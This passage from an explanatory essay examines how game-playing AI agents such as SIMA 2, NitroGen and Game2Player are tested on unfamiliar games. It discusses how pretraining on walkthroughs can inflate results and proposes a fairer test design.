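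The headline figure of 52% is for combat in the role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings. It is a relative improvement, so it could mean a rise in the success rate from 25% to 38%. Navigation improved by 25%, but tasks that used mechanics specific to the game improved by only 5%. NitroGen evidently learned ways of fighting and moving that are common to many games, but very little that helped with unfamiliar rules.

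NitroGen had learned from many hours of the test game before it was tested, so the experiment can't show how it would have performed zero-shot, without any training on that game. The experiment does show that training on earlier games made this learning more effective, and it includes a comparison with an untrained network, which the IPR experiment lacks.

### New titles without practice

*SIMA 2* (2025) reports a test that comes closer to that situation. Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained a version of its Gemini model to follow written instructions in ten virtual worlds, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Without training it further, they then tested it in Minecraft and in *ASKA*, a game about building a Viking village. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor did so in two.

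That figure counts categories rather than successful attempts. Each category had 15 different starting situations, so an agent that succeeded once in each of 26 categories and failed in all the others would have succeeded in only 3.5% of all its attempts. The team also tested people who had never played the games, and they succeeded on their first attempts about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 *ASKA* tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of such beginners but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often explored badly.

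Both games call for gathering, building and fighting, which SIMA 2 had practised elsewhere. *The Gunk*, an adventure game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, introduced a new mechanic. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person gave it instructions. It worked out how to use the device partly from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD". A person might well do the same, so this is good evidence of flexibility, but the agent didn't have to discover the mechanic by experiment. The team gives no success rate for this game.

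*Game2Player* (2026) has a clearer comparison. Its developers used a coding agent to adapt web games into 568 training environments, then trained a model on 307 hours of play in them. On GameWorld, whose games were not part of the training, the model's progress rose from 30.0% to 53.1%. Both scores come from the same model, before and after this training, so general knowledge from its earlier training can't alone explain the difference. However, popular browser games have many imitations, and if the model had trained on a close copy of *Pac-Man*, for example, *Pac-Man* would not be entirely new to it.

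A test can also use game engines that were absent from training. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a model trained on 150 hours of scripted play in Minecraft and Roblox and tested in *Doom* and in games built with Unreal Engine 5. Its developers chose the training games partly by estimating which skills public benchmarks require. This is a sensible way to train a useful agent, but it means that a game in an unseen engine may still require skills the model was deliberately trained on.

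### Walkthroughs and gameplay videos

A game left out of an agent's practice may still be in the data that trained its underlying model. The training data for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model inside IPR, may include a walkthrough of any of the held-out games, with details such as a boss's weak point. Evaluators of goal-directed reasoning could then mistake a plan recalled from a walkthrough for one the agent worked out.

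What the model had already read can't easily explain why IPR improved with more training games, because every version started from the same model. But practice may have taught it to use what it had read. The SIMA Team found that Gemini models without game training succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the training worlds, so reading alone wasn't enough for them to play well. Running the same untrained models in Minecraft and *ASKA* would help show how much of SIMA 2's success there came from its training in other games.

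The SIMA 2 team chose Minecraft partly to see how far the agent could draw on Gemini's existing knowledge of the game, and chose *ASKA* because it was recent. An early version of *ASKA* went on sale in June 2024, about a year and a half before the paper, so Gemini's training data may also have included guides and videos about it. The team avoided this problem completely by testing SIMA 2 in new worlds that Genie 3 generated on demand. SIMA 2 could find its way to landmarks there, but that task didn't require it to learn new rules.

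| Study | What was new | Help with the test game itself |
|---|---|---|
| *Sonic* benchmark and Procgen | Levels | Practice on other levels |
| Zhou and colleagues | Levels, from new random seeds | Practice with other seeds |
| *IPR-1* | Titles, probably in known genres | Possibly a table of controls |
| Magne and colleagues | Titles, with some new mechanics | Hours of recorded play |
| *Game2Player* | Titles | Written rules and controls |
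| *SIMA 2* in Minecraft and *ASKA* | Titles with familiar skills | Written tasks, and possibly guides in pretraining |
| *SIMA 2* in *The Gunk* | A mechanic | A person's instructions and on-screen hints |
| *SIMA 2* in Genie 3 worlds | Worlds absent from pretraining | Written instructions |
| ARC-AGI-3's private games | Mechanics, in games absent from pretraining | Only what the agent finds out while playing |

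Private games such as ARC-AGI-3's are the best protection against a model having trained on walkthroughs, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the game screens to its developer's servers. The games' owners then have to trust the developer not to train on those screens, or keep making new games.

A useful test for G2U would pair each old title with a newly made game of the same genre and similar difficulty, and have both people and agents play them for the first time. If people did equally well on both but an agent did much better on the old games, the likely reason would be that it had read about them in training. An agent that did as well on the new games would have shown that it can play without a walkthrough. To test whether it can also learn new physics, the designers would have to change how things move in some of the new games and leave the rest unchanged.
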